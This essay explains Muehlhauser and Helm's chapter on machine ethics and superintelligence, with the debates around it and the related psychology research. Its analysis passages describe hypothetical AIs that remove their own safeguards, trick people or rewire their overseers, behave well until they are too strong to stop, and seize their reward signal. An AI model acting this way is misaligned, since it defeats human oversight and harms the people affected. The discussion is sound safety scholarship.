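# Muehlhauser and Helm's "The Singularity and Machine Ethics": Machine Ethics Meets Friendly AI

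## Machine ethics, Friendly AI and the origin of the chapter

"The Singularity and Machine Ethics" is a 2012 book chapter about the goals people should give a machine far more capable than they are. Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm wrote it while working at the Singularity Institute, a research nonprofit in San Francisco later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The "singularity" of the title is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems keep improving AI systems until machines far surpass humans. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965.

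Muehlhauser and Helm wrote for two groups of researchers who had worked mostly apart, though both wanted to know how to make machines behave well. The first group, in the academic field of machine ethics, focused on near-future robots and software. The second had formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky, also of the Singularity Institute, and worried about an AI that improves itself until nobody can control it. Yudkowsky called the problem of making such an AI good for humans "Friendly AI".

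### Machine ethics

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines take moral considerations into account when they act. It became an organised field in 2005, when AAAI, the main society of AI researchers in the United States, held a symposium on it. The computer scientist Michael Anderson, the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen chaired the symposium. In *Robot Be Good*, Anderson and Anderson call it the first international symposium on the subject. The programme included a design for a utilitarian mobile robot and a paper on Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics (AAAI 2005). Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen published *Moral Machines* in 2009, and the Andersons edited a collection, *Machine Ethics*, for Cambridge University Press in 2011.

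Wallach, a lecturer in bioethics at Yale, and Allen, a philosopher of science at Indiana University, had set out their programme some years earlier with the consultant Iva Smit. In *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006), they called for "artificial moral agents", machines whose decisions are sensitive to moral considerations such as privacy, civil liberties and the welfare of others. They set aside whether a machine could be a moral agent in the full sense, with free will and perhaps consciousness. The engineering task was to get machines to act as if they were moral agents.

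Their examples came from technology already in use. Allen once drove from Texas to California without using a particular credit card until he needed fuel near the Pacific coast. The card company's computer found no trail of purchases across the country and flagged the account as suspicious. A human agent removed the flag after hearing his explanation by telephone. The stakes were low in this case, but an automated medical system might refuse someone a life-saving operation in much the same way. The three authors wanted such a system to recognise the harm in its options before choosing among them.

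Machine ethicists distinguish two ways to build this sensitivity in. A top-down designer writes a moral theory or a set of rules into the machine. The organisers of the 2005 symposium did this with act utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one with the best net consequences for everyone it affects. For each person and each possible action, their program takes the intensity of the pleasure or displeasure (on a scale from 2 to −2, for instance), its duration and its probability, and computes

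total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability),

where the sum runs over all the people affected. An action that offers one person a pleasure of intensity 2 for three days, at even odds, scores 3. The program recommends whichever action has the highest total.

In the bottom-up approach, a designer has the machine learn from cases. The philosopher Marcello Guarini trained a small neural network on examples of killing and letting die, each described by its motive and consequences and labeled "acceptable" or "unacceptable". The network then gave plausible verdicts on new cases, though nobody had given it a rule. But Guarini concluded that principles are still needed, because an agent has to be able to question and revise what it learned from its first cases.

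Superintelligent machines had little place in machine ethics at first. Allen and colleagues described their interest as "the incremental steps arising from present technologies" and said that they were not futurists. Bill Hibbard had been writing about superintelligent machines since 2001. In his *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*, he complained that the symposium had rejected his paper on their ethics and politics and offered him a poster and a short abstract instead. Hibbard blamed poor reviewing, and one rejection is weak evidence about a whole field.

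### Friendly AI

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a nearly book-length study, Yudkowsky (2001) defined Friendly AI as the production of actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. *What is Friendly AI?*, a shorter introduction from the same year, defines it more plainly as an AI whose actions are, on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity. The capital F marks "Friendly" as a technical term, which does not imply that the machine has anything like the human instinct for friendship.

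The longer definition covers every system past the planning threshold, including one that has quickly improved itself far beyond human ability. A solution therefore can't depend on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because it would fail as the AI became more capable. Yudkowsky also thought it prudent to assume that nobody will be able to constrain the AI by force. Given both restrictions, a solution has to depend on what the AI is trying to do.

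Yudkowsky's clearest explanation of why a very intelligent machine would not arrive at decent goals by itself is in his chapter "Friendly Artificial Intelligence". It appeared alongside Muehlhauser and Helm's chapter in *Singularity Hypotheses*, a 2012 volume edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues. Yudkowsky first explains why people expect otherwise. Humans evolved to predict other humans by imagining themselves in the other's place, which works because all humans share the same basic mental machinery. People do the same with any kind of "intelligence". Yudkowsky cites an experiment by the psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil, whose subjects professed to believe that God can be in many places at once but retold stories as though God were in one place doing one thing at a time. Subjects who heard the same stories about a superintelligent computer made the same mistake, though less strongly.

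Possible designs for a mind, however, far outnumber the human ones. Yudkowsky therefore prefers the term "optimization process", meaning a system that steers the future into a small target region of possible outcomes. If a friend drives you to the airport through a city you do not know, you cannot predict the turns, but you can predict where you will end up because you know the target. If you know only that the driver is skilled, you can predict neither the route nor the destination. Similarly, greater intelligence makes a machine better at reaching its target but does not determine what that target is.

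Yudkowsky uses the term Giant Cheesecake Fallacy for the mistake of assuming that an AI will do something because it could. His example is the argument that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes because a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, which leaves out any motive for baking them. He says pessimists also need a premise about the AI's motives to get from "AI could wipe out humanity" to "AI will". He raises the same objection against people who think Friendly AI is impossible because a powerful AI could rewrite any goal its makers gave it. The AI would also need a reason to do so. Yudkowsky, for example, would not knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he now prefers that people not die.

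An AI might still damage its goals by mistake while rewriting itself. He notes that chip designers use machine-checked proofs to verify hardware with 155 million transistors. He suggests that an AI might check changes to its own code in a similar way, but doesn't develop the idea.

Most of the danger in Yudkowsky's account comes from the builders, who can fail in two ways. Philosophical failure means building the wrong thing. His example is a programmer who writes communism, or any other favourite political system, into an AI, sincerely believing it will make people happy. Because the programmer has specified the means and not the end, the AI can't drop communism when the evidence goes against it. Technical failure means that the code doesn't do what its programmers think it does. Yudkowsky retells a story, which he admits may be apocryphal, about an army neural network that seemed to detect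 camouflaged tanks but had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, because the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days. He applies its lesson to Hibbard's 2001 proposal to train machines to recognise human happiness in faces, voices and posture and to make that happiness their basic value. A weak machine could satisfy its training only by pleasing people, but a vastly stronger one might fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces if the network scored those as highly as real ones. Hibbard replied that the tank analogy does not hold for reinforcement learning in general, and by 2004 he had replaced the proposal with one in which people's expressions of agreement correct the machine's model of happiness.

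Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligent machine could know its makers had not meant this and still do it. In his account, the code is the AI itself, not a set of instructions for it to review, so a better understanding of its makers' intentions would not change its behaviour unless someone had written it to care about them. He considers writing such code a major technical problem and offers no method for it. Allen criticised the lack of a method in a printed reply, and added that Yudkowsky had cited nothing more recent than 2004, which left out most of machine ethics.

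### Two sets of assumptions

The two groups disagreed more about the machine than about morality. Allen and colleagues wrote that one likely product of their field was a robot with "bounded morality", which behaves inoffensively as long as the situations it meets fit the constraints its designers foresaw. If engineers could not build or manage artificial moral agents well enough, people would have to step in more often. That fallback makes an imperfect machine tolerable, because when a hospital robot makes a bad choice, somebody notices and the next version is better.

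Friendly AI has no such fallback, and its designers cannot foresee everything it will do. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, and Yudkowsky explain the second point in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* with Deep Blue, the program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Deep Blue's programmers could not have listed its moves in advance without limiting it to their own level of play, but they could trust that its moves would tend towards a win. The makers of a general AI, one that works across many domains, are in the same position with far more at stake. They cannot inspect each action beforehand, so they have to specify good behaviour through its distant consequences and verify what the system is trying to achieve. By comparison, keeping a robot arm from crushing passers-by is an ordinary engineering problem, no harder morally than making a sofa flame-retardant.

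A moral theory that gives sensible answers in most cases is a useful component if people can still correct the machine after it starts to act. If they cannot, the cases where the theory fails matter most, because a powerful optimiser may steer towards them.

Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009) tried to put this to machine ethicists three years before Muehlhauser and Helm did. In *Machine ethics and superintelligence*, a three-page paper for a computing and philosophy conference in Tokyo, they observed that the field typically considers agents with autonomy somewhere between that of current machines and that of humans, and assumes that a surrounding human society develops the agents' designs step by step. They granted that these assumptions fit the near future well and make the design problem much simpler. But the assumptions need not hold for machines at or above the human level, and they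 thought the possible impact of those machines was large enough to justify analysis in advance.

Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009) examined consequentialism in more detail in *Which consequentialism?*, a companion paper at the same conference. They pointed out that theories which judge acts by their results differ on many points, and that people's intuitions conflict about how to settle them. A designer who chooses consequentialism therefore still has to decide what the machine will do. They concluded that machine ethics would need moral psychology to succeed fully.

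Some people on the Friendly AI side doubted that engaging with machine ethics was worthwhile. On LessWrong, a discussion site for Yudkowsky's circle and its readers, one commenter granted that making robots behave well was a reasonable problem, but thought it resembled Friendly AI only on the surface, because both involve a machine's moral valuation of its decisions. Another participant replied that the group had dismissed the academic literature hastily and might have missed something, since nobody had searched it thoroughly. The first commenter's doubt is reasonable for engineering, where methods for bounded robots may well not carry over. It is weaker for moral theory, because utilitarianism and Kant's ethics are candidates for either kind of machine, and one can ask what each would lead to if a very powerful machine followed it.

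### The chapter and its publication

Muehlhauser and Helm's chapter began when a reader suggested that Muehlhauser send an abstract to the editors of a planned book on the singularity. He then asked LessWrong for comments in a post titled *Draft of Muehlhauser & Helm, ‘The Singularity and Machine Ethics’*, which linked to a preprint by the end of March 2012. One reader felt that Muehlhauser's institute finally had a really good introduction to the issue and a realistic chance of attracting academic interest. Another thought the central thought experiment, about a genie that enforces a moral theory to the letter, seemed contrived. A third objected that the draft spent a long time on the problem, said very little about solutions and then stopped abruptly.

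Springer published the book, *Singularity Hypotheses*, later that year. Eden and colleagues placed the chapter first in a part on concerns about artificial superintelligence and followed it with a short reply by the philosopher Jordi Vallverdú. Most chapters have such a reply, often from a critic, and a whole part of the book is devoted to sceptics. One of the editors, James Moor, was already well known in machine ethics for distinguishing machines whose designers have constrained them to behave well from machines that reason from ethical principles themselves.

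The institute also published the text separately, with minor changes, as *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm 2012). Both titles pair machine ethics with the singularity, or intelligence explosion, which most machine ethicists had not taken into account.

Muehlhauser and Helm limited their subject to a single AI, although they thought that several competing AIs might be even less predictable, and they left out machines modelled on the human brain. They assumed that the AI's goal system, the part that determines what it pursues, is a utility function. This function assigns a number to each state of the world, and the AI works towards states with high numbers. They excluded the reinforcement learners of their day, which pursue only a reward signal, partly because such an agent may seize control of the signal and ignore the world.

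Muehlhauser and Helm argue that a self-improving AI could become so powerful that humans could not stop it from achieving its goals, which would be disastrous if those goals differed from ours. They think giving it the right goals beforehand may be the only lasting solution, but human values are complex and hard to specify, and no existing moral theory is known to be safe for the purpose. They therefore consider it most promising to build on what people would want after ideal reflection, with fuller knowledge and more consistent desires, rather than on what they want now.

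## The Golem Genie: what happens when a powerful machine follows a moral theory to the letter

Before presenting their thought experiment about a genie, Muehlhauser and Helm replace the word "superintelligence," which they think misleads people because "intelligence" sounds like praise. Laypeople associate intelligence with carefulness, social competence and honesty. Even an AI researcher, J. Storrs Hall, suggested that machines may become more moral than humans, partly because people with high IQs commit fewer crimes. Muehlhauser and Helm reply that a machine has neither the brain nor the social life that might explain this pattern in humans.

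Muehlhauser and Helm write "machine superoptimizer" instead of "machine superintelligence", meaning a machine that is very good at achieving its goals, whatever they are, in many environments. It doesn't have to be conscious. If its goal is to maximise the number of paperclips, its skill at this is no reason to expect it to be honest, to decide that it has made enough, or to be persuaded by a moral argument.

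This machine fits the limits that Muehlhauser and Helm set on their subject. It is a single AI that pursues a utility function, not a reward signal, and because it isn't modelled on a human brain, it doesn't inherit human common sense. They doubted that the reinforcement learners of their day could become superintelligent, since a system with no model of itself can't protect or improve its own hardware. The assumption that the machine has a utility function matters most for what follows, because it separates the machine's goal from everything else the machine knows.

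### Fifty years to choose a morality

Philosophers test moral theories by looking for cases where the theories have repugnant implications. Hedonistic utilitarianism, which holds that only pleasure has value, implies that a person ought to plug into a machine that supplies endless pleasant experiences. A theory of strict duties might forbid someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch from stopping to save the victim of a car crash. More sophisticated theories have their own counterexamples. Muehlhauser and Helm call this the "moral theory merry-go-round" and ask what would happen if someone applied one of the theories everywhere.

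Muehlhauser and Helm imagine an unstoppably powerful genie that appears and announces that it will return in fifty years. You must then give it a consistent set of moral principles, which it will enforce with great precision throughout the universe. If you have nothing ready that covers every possible situation, it will adopt the first logically coherent moral theory that anyone states to it. The choice is permanent, and the genie will make no exceptions, even to satisfy desires it had before. They call it a Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that in some stories does exactly what it is told. In one, the golem polishes a dish until it is as thin as paper.

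They expect any existing theory to go wrong in the genie's hands because of two properties:

- Superpower: the genie can reshape reality on an unprecedented scale, so it will reach its goals by very efficient methods that nobody expected.
- Literalness: the genie recognises only precise specifications of rules and values, and so acts in ways that violate common sense.

The Golem Genie is dangerous because it is both powerful and literal. People can correct the mistakes of a literal machine that has little power, and a powerful machine that acted on what people meant would not follow a badly worded instruction to the letter.

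Muehlhauser had defined the same two properties slightly earlier, in MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, first published in 2011. In the FAQ, literalness means that a machine decides by the mechanisms it has, not by what its designers hoped those mechanisms would do. This definition is better because it allows for a machine that understands its designers perfectly and still pursues something else, whereas the chapter's wording suggests a machine that cannot grasp anything vague. Much of the later dispute depended on this difference.

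### Running the theories

Muehlhauser and Helm then consider what a superoptimizer would do with several moral theories. A programmer who wants it to maximise pleasure has to say exactly what pleasure is. One candidate definition comes from neuroscience, where an emerging consensus holds that pleasure is a "pleasure gloss" and not a sensation. Certain "hedonic hotspots" in the brain add this gloss to sensations as extra neural activity. A machine with this definition could use drugs, surgery or nanotechnology to add as much gloss as possible to everything people feel. Or it could pick one experience that takes few resources to supply, such as lying still on the ground, and rewire everyone's brain to add the gloss to it.

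A broader definition of pleasure counts any reward signal, whether in a brain or a computer. The machine would then have no particular need for humans to produce pleasure. It could fill its surroundings with trillions of tiny digital minds, each raising its reward signal to the highest number it can store.

Negative utilitarianism, which aims at the least suffering, fares worse. The surest way to end human suffering is to kill every human painlessly.

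Muehlhauser and Helm think a machine that maximises the satisfaction of human desires would probably score higher by changing what people want, because desires conflict. Suppose that Ann and Ben each want only to win the same race, and Carla wants only a garden. If the machine leaves their desires alone, it can satisfy at most two of the three people, Carla and one of the runners. If it rewires all three to want only to lie on the ground, it can satisfy them all. With a hundred such runners and one prize, rewiring satisfies 100 desires instead of one. Deceiving the losers into thinking they had won wouldn't help, because Muehlhauser and Helm count a desire as satisfied only if what the person wants really happens.

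A single person's preferences also conflict with each other. They change, for instance, with how someone describes the options, and no possible world satisfies an inconsistent set of preferences. Rewiring people removes this obstacle too.

The score depends on which desires count. If the machine counts only the desires that Ann, Ben and Carla had at the start, rewiring scores zero and the garden plus one victory scores two. This prevents the rewiring, but the machine would then ignore every desire that people acquire later, and it would still have to handle the inconsistent ones.

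A designer might try to prevent these outcomes with rules that forbid killing and rewiring. Muehlhauser and Helm first raise the familiar problems with rules: they can conflict or fail to cover a situation, and a ban on harming humans gives no guidance when every available action, including doing nothing, harms someone. They then consider how the rule is built into the machine.

A safeguard outside the machine's goal system is an obstacle to the machine's goals. The machine might delete the code that contains the safeguard or build other machines without it. The FAQ discusses filters that cancel harmful actions and censors that detect harmful plans, and adds that the machine might trick people into removing them. For each further safeguard to work, people would again have to outwit a machine far more ingenious than they are.

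If the rule is part of the machine's goal system, the machine has no motive to remove it. But the designer must still define "harm", which raises the same problem as defining pleasure. If harm is defined as pain, the machine can satisfy the rule by rewiring people so that they feel no pain.

Muehlhauser and Helm also reject machines that learn ethics from cases, on the ground that such a machine may learn the wrong principle.

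### Danaher's reconstruction

Muehlhauser and Helm never set their argument out in steps. John Danaher, a lecturer in law in Galway, did it for them in a two-part essay for the IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He calls the result the "Doomsday Argument":

1. If something vastly more powerful than humans has goals that conflict with ours, doom for us is likely to follow.
2. Any superintelligent AI that people create is likely to be vastly more powerful than humans.
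3. Any such AI is likely to have goals that conflict with ours.
4. Therefore, if there is such an AI, doom for us is likely to follow.

Danaher notes that some people reject the claim about power, because they think engineers could confine a superintelligent AI to a "box" from which it cannot act on the world. Muehlhauser and Helm concentrate on the claim about conflicting goals. They defend it by attacking what Danaher calls the naive response, which is to program the machine to want what we want. He points out that "we" can't mean everyone alive, since many people have violent or self-destructive aims. He therefore restates the response as a proposal to give the machine the best moral values or rules available. In the second part of the IEET essay, he turns the tests of pleasure, suffering, desire and rules into an argument against that proposal:

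1. If the best available moral values or rules have disastrous implications when followed strictly, a superintelligent AI that has them is likely to bring those implications about.
2. The best available values and rules do have at least one such implication.
3. Therefore, even an AI with the best available morality is likely to be unfriendly.

Muehlhauser and Helm base their claim that the best moral theories have disastrous implications on a sample, and they concede that they can't show it for every theory yet conceived. They list thirteen that they do not examine, including rule utilitarianism, contractarian theories and the philosopher W. D. Ross's theory of several basic duties that a person must weigh against one another. They invite readers to apply the "machine superoptimizer test" to these themselves. Omitting Ross is awkward in a chapter for machine ethicists, because the organisers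 of the 2005 symposium had used his theory in their own work. The theories that fail most dramatically in the chapter each tell the machine to maximise or minimise a single quantity. A theory with several competing values might fail as well, but Muehlhauser and Helm don't show how.

An ordinary philosophical counterexample is also too weak for the argument, because it shows only that a theory gives a bad answer somewhere. A superoptimizer steers towards whichever reachable world its theory ranks highest, so a theory could misjudge many cases and still be safe, as long as that world is good. The tests of pleasure, suffering and desire concern the top-ranked world, so they are much stronger evidence than the broken lunch date.

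A convinced hedonist could accept the result, arguing that a universe packed with blissful digital minds is the best one and that our dislike of it is a prejudice. Muehlhauser and Helm have no refutation of this, and they avoid the debate about what morality rests on. They claim only that no theory found so far would produce a universe we want. This is enough for their purpose, because few people would give the genie a theory whose best outcome has no people in it.

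Danaher raises a more general worry about standards of proof. Philosophers usually treat one possible counterexample as fatal to a theory, and people who warn about AI seem to apply the same standard to safety, rejecting any design that could lead to disaster in some physically possible world. He sketches a defence: a vastly powerful machine might eventually be able to bring about any physically possible world, so all of them have to be safe. He leaves the question open. The standard looks too strict for the machine in the chapter, which would bring about only the world it chose, not every world it could. But that choice depends on methods its designers have not thought of, so they can't easily predict it.

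Nick Bostrom distrusts the natural remedy, testing the machine first, because a machine with unfriendly goals could behave well until it is too strong for anyone to stop. He calls this problem the "treacherous turn". In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), Danaher compares Bostrom's reasoning to a defence of belief in God, on which suffering that looks pointless is no evidence of pointless suffering, because God may have reasons beyond our understanding. Both arguments appeal to a superior mind to block an ordinary inference from how things look to how they are. Danaher argues that if no amount of good behaviour could count in a machine's favour, then either the case for doom has proved too much or there is one more reason to fear building the machine.

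### Would a clever machine misunderstand?

The claim that a superintelligent AI would bring about a moral theory's disastrous implications assumes that the AI would follow the theory literally, and critics had attacked that assumption well before the chapter appeared. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) answered Yudkowsky's scenario of an AI that fills the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. He said the scenario contradicts itself by assuming that the AI is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley from a human face. In a fuller version of the reply, which Yudkowsky quotes in *Magical Categories*, Hibbard adds that anyone able to build a superintelligence will also be able to build a system that recognizes human expressions more accurately than any person does.

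Yudkowsky later replied that a million training examples might not rule out every smiley that such an AI could engineer. He added that even an AI with perfect recognition would fill the galaxy with as many genuine smiling human faces as the matter there allows. The second reply is stronger because the outcome is disastrous even if everything Hibbard claims about intelligence is true.

Richard Loosemore made the most elaborate version of the objection in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* (2015). He took the prospect of powerful AI seriously and had co-written a chapter in *Singularity Hypotheses* arguing that an intelligence explosion is probable. He criticises a passage in Muehlhauser's FAQ about a superintelligence that maximises human happiness by rewiring people to be happiest when sitting quietly in jars, an outcome similar to the example of people lying on the ground.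 Loosemore calls such a machine the Maverick Nanny. An earlier version of the passage described the machine as having "benevolence towards humanity", which he found absurd. The FAQ now says "superficially benevolent".

Loosemore argues that any superintelligent machine would know that its own reasoning can fail. Its programmers, and everyone else, would be telling it that the plan with the jars came from such a failure. To go ahead, the machine would have to treat its conclusions as beyond question. Loosemore calls this the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility" and quotes Muehlhauser and Helm's definition of literalness as a clear statement of it. The machine's design would be contradictory, because it would know it is fallible but have to act as if it were infallible. If it could ignore so much evidence about the jars, it would have done the same on other occasions and never become superintelligent.

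One of the first commenters on Loosemore's essay replied with an example. Suppose programmers mean "benevolence" but write a definition, B001, that differs from it. The finished machine may work out that they meant something else, B002, but it has no reason to switch, because it maximises B001. Loosemore treats the plan with the jars as a mistake in reasoning, but if the jars yield the most B001, the machine has reasoned correctly. Knowing that it is fallible gives it reason to double-check whether the jars are the best route to B001, but not to pursue something else.

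MIRI's 2017 technical agenda makes the same point about people. Humans have learned that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but this has not made them find contraception abhorrent.

So a machine can understand an intention without acting on it, but this reply doesn't rule out Loosemore's practical suggestion. He proposes that designers write code that makes the machine check each plan with its programmers and rank efficiency low among its priorities. Yudkowsky had considered such checks and feared that the machine would rewire the programmers so that they approved. Loosemore asks why the machine would not have to check with them before rewiring them. That is a fair question about a badly designed check, but a goal of never upsetting people has loopholes too. Yudkowsky's older essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes an imaginary device that grants wishes by resetting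 time until the right future occurs. The device avoids any future in which the user presses its regret button. When a wish goes wrong, a falling, burning beam crushes the user before he can press the button.

Danaher cites a more practical objection from the blogger Alexander Kruel, who thinks that people who warn about AI neglect how programmers work. Developers would presumably abandon a machine that kept doing bizarre things. That is true of failures that show up early, but the developers of Yudkowsky's smiling-face machine would notice nothing wrong until it was more capable than they were.

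### The dispute after language models

Matthew Barnett's 2023 post *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* checks part of this against GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable language model. Barnett grants that MIRI's researchers always expected a superintelligence to understand human values, and always thought it would be hard to make one care about them. But he says they also described it as hard to produce an explicit function for rating how good any outcome is, one that people could read and build into a machine. In his view, GPT-4 came close to providing such a function. When asked whether an outcome was good or bad, it answered about as sensibly as an ordinary person. It also generally did what users meant rather than what they literally said.

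He has good evidence about what MIRI's researchers expected. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of MIRI discussed the enchanted broom from Disney's *Fantasia*, which keeps filling a cauldron until the room floods, and called it "pretty realistic" as fictional AI goes. In 2010, Yudkowsky had praised someone else's remark that controlling the Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, conceded that neither he nor Yudkowsky had expected AI to be so good at language so early.

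Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict people's judgements. Values are complex, so a lot has to go into the machine's preferences, and a machine can have an accurate model of human values without preferring what humans value. Another participant remarked that a short program could also call a random telephone number and ask whoever answered what is good, which nobody would call progress. The comparison is unfair to language models, because one built into a superintelligent machine might be able to follow its plans and keep up with its decisions, which a stranger on the telephone could not do.

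A year later Barnett restated his main point more simply. Many people around 2015, he wrote, expected a general AI to carry out a slightly wrong goal with rigid literalness, but language models usually don't behave like that. He is right, and this counts against the chapter's definition of literalness as recognising only precise specifications, which describes GPT-4 poorly.

It does less to weaken the argument about superpower. Suppose engineers used a language model's ratings of outcomes as a superoptimizer's utility function. The machine would search for the outcome the model rates highest, including outcomes unlike anything in its training data, and one badly mistaken rating could lead to disaster. The model's good answers to ordinary questions are weak evidence that it would rate such extreme outcomes correctly.

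Training shaped GPT-4's behaviour, and nobody wrote its goals down as a utility function, so the worry has changed. Joe Carlsmith, in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, discusses the version in Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect training to give an AI strange drives that happen to earn high reward but would lead to catastrophe in a more powerful system or in unfamiliar situations. This argument still assumes superpower, but it no longer assumes a programmer who writes down the wrong moral theory. Carlsmith thinks it has force, though he is less worried than they are. The analogy with natural selection is weaker here, because evolution shaped creatures that had no concept of genetic fitness, whereas a language model learns human moral concepts from an enormous amount of human writing. Those concepts could shape its goals, though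 nothing guarantees that they will.

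## Why human values are hard to specify, and the proposal to extrapolate them

The counterexamples of moral philosophy rest on intuition, and Muehlhauser and Helm thought cognitive science might offer stronger evidence that human values are hard to specify. They argued that people don't know their own desires or what causes their moral judgments, and that the brain computes value in a complicated way. Some of the experiments they cited have held up much better than others since 2012.

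### What people know about their own values

Their main example is an experiment with swapped photographs. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people fifteen pairs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at once, and at most 26% when everything they said in interviews afterwards was counted. When they missed a swap, they usually explained a choice they hadn't made, with as much detail and confidence as they explained their real choices. One person had picked a blond woman, received a photograph of a dark-haired one, and claimed to have picked her for her dark hair.

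Muehlhauser and Helm get two details of the study wrong. They describe the participants as male, but 70 of the 120 were women. They also present "I like her smile" as a reason invented by people who had chosen a solemn-faced woman. In the original study, a participant who had chosen a smiling woman was handed the photograph of a solemn one and said she was chosen because she smiled. Johansson and colleagues count this as a truthful report, because it can only refer to the woman the participant first chose.

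The basic result has held up, but its interpretation is disputed. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) ran a computer version with 32 people in Singapore, who reported 17% of the swaps at once. By the time the researchers had asked about problems with the task, 75% of participants had mentioned a swap at some point. The swaps also shifted people's ratings towards the faces they had supposedly chosen, but this effect was gone about two weeks later.

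Researchers in Tübingen then tested whether people notice swaps and keep quiet. In two computer experiments, reported in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), they measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. Pupils widened after swaps whether or not the person said anything. Afterward, the researchers revealed the trick and asked people to pick out the swapped pairs. From this they estimate that people had noticed about 65% of the swaps they never mentioned. Some people thought they had pressed the wrong key, and others took the wrong picture to be part of the experiment and made up reasons for choosing it anyway.

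That estimate comes mostly from colour photographs of varied scenes, which are easy to remember. With black-and-white faces, more like the original material, participants later identified only 20 of 68 unreported swaps. The card trick may also fool people more thoroughly than a computer does. But politeness plays a part. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues found in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (2025) that people report more swaps when the experimenter seems unreliable. So when people invent a reason for a choice, it is weaker evidence that they don't know their own desires than Muehlhauser and Helm assumed, especially when the choice hardly matters to them.

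Their second example is a patient whose brain hemispheres no longer communicated. Researchers showed the word "walk" to his right hemisphere only, and he got up and walked away. When they asked why, he said he wanted a drink from the fridge. His left hemisphere, which produced this answer, had not seen the word. The case shows that a brain can produce a sincere but false explanation of its own behaviour, but not how often healthy people do this.

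The evidence on moral judgment is the weakest. Muehlhauser and Helm write that the smell of fresh bread, a trace of foul-smelling spray and feeling clean all significantly affect people's moral judgments. The study they cite for pleasant smells concerned, according to its title, task performance and helping, not moral judgment. The foul-spray finding belongs to a larger literature on whether disgust from an unrelated source makes people condemn others more harshly. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does incidental disgust amplify moral judgment?*, combined 50 published and unpublished studies and found an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations, strongest for tastes and smells. After they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the average was −0.01. They conclude that the findings count against strong claims that emotion drives moral judgment. Muehlhauser and Helm make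 such a claim when they write that rule-based moral thinking may mostly be a rationalisation of emotional reactions. A later paper, *People who seem disgusting seem more immoral*, treats it as unclear whether the disgust effect exists.

Research on cleanliness is no more reliable. The study that Muehlhauser and Helm cite found that feeling clean makes moral judgments harsher, but Simone Schnall and colleagues had reported in 2008 that it makes them milder. When David Johnson and colleagues repeated Schnall's experiments in 2014 with many more people, they found no effect.

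Muehlhauser and Helm's evidence from neuroeconomics, the study of how brains make choices, is stronger. Neuroscientists have found neurons in primates whose firing rates track how much value the animal expects from each available action. At least two processes contribute to these values. "Model-free" valuation is habitual and makes an action more likely if it was rewarded before. "Model-based" valuation is goal-directed and relies on predicting what an action will lead to. The resulting values also depend on a shifting reference point, such as what the person is looking at or already owns.

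Nathaniel Daw and colleagues, whose 2011 study the chapter cites, separated habit from planning with a game. A player chooses one of two symbols. Each symbol usually leads to its own second screen, where the player may win money, but occasionally leads to the other symbol's screen. If the player wins after one of these unusual turns, habit favours choosing the same symbol again, but a planner switches because the other symbol leads more often to the screen that paid. People's choices showed both tendencies. In 2020, however, Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare found that players with fuller instructions planned almost all the time. They also showed that a player who plans with a mistaken idea of the game can appear to be acting from habit. People do have habits, but telling habit from planning in their choices is harder than it seemed in 2012.

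In the first part of his IEET essay, Danaher doubts that any of this improves the chapter's critique and promises to explain why. In the second part, he says only that the brain's complex and sometimes contradictory ways of valuing would cause problems for an AI modelled on it, a kind of AI that the chapter leaves out. He is still right to doubt that the psychology strengthens the attack on moral theories, because a universe filled with tiny blissful minds is unwelcome whether or not people can explain why they prefer one face to another. The psychology matters more to an engineer who hopes to ask people what they value, or watch what they choose, and then build the results into a machine.

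### From desires about desires to CEV

Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that such an engineer is looking for the wrong thing, because people often want their desires to be different. Mary wants to eat cake but wishes she didn't. Anthony, a sociopath, reads about altruism and wishes he cared about helping others. Ryan has lost his sexual desire for his wife after a brain injury and would like it back. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called desires about one's own desires "second-order desires". A machine that served only first-order desires would bring Mary cake and do nothing to help Anthony care about others.

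People can also revise their preferences and general principles to fit each other. Mary might adopt a policy of eating only what is good for her, find that it rules out cake at her daughter's wedding, and relax the policy. When no such conflicts remain, she has reached what philosophers call reflective equilibrium. According to "ideal preference" or "full information" theories of value, what is good for a person is what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts and her desires were consistent. Muehlhauser and Helm call working out such values "value extrapolation" and propose it as the basis for a machine's goals.

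Yudkowsky had already applied the idea to all of humanity in his 2004 proposal for coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). The first AI able to improve itself into a superoptimizer would work out what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and "had grown up farther together". These wishes would guide the AI where they agree. The AI would also extrapolate and interpret them in the way people wish.

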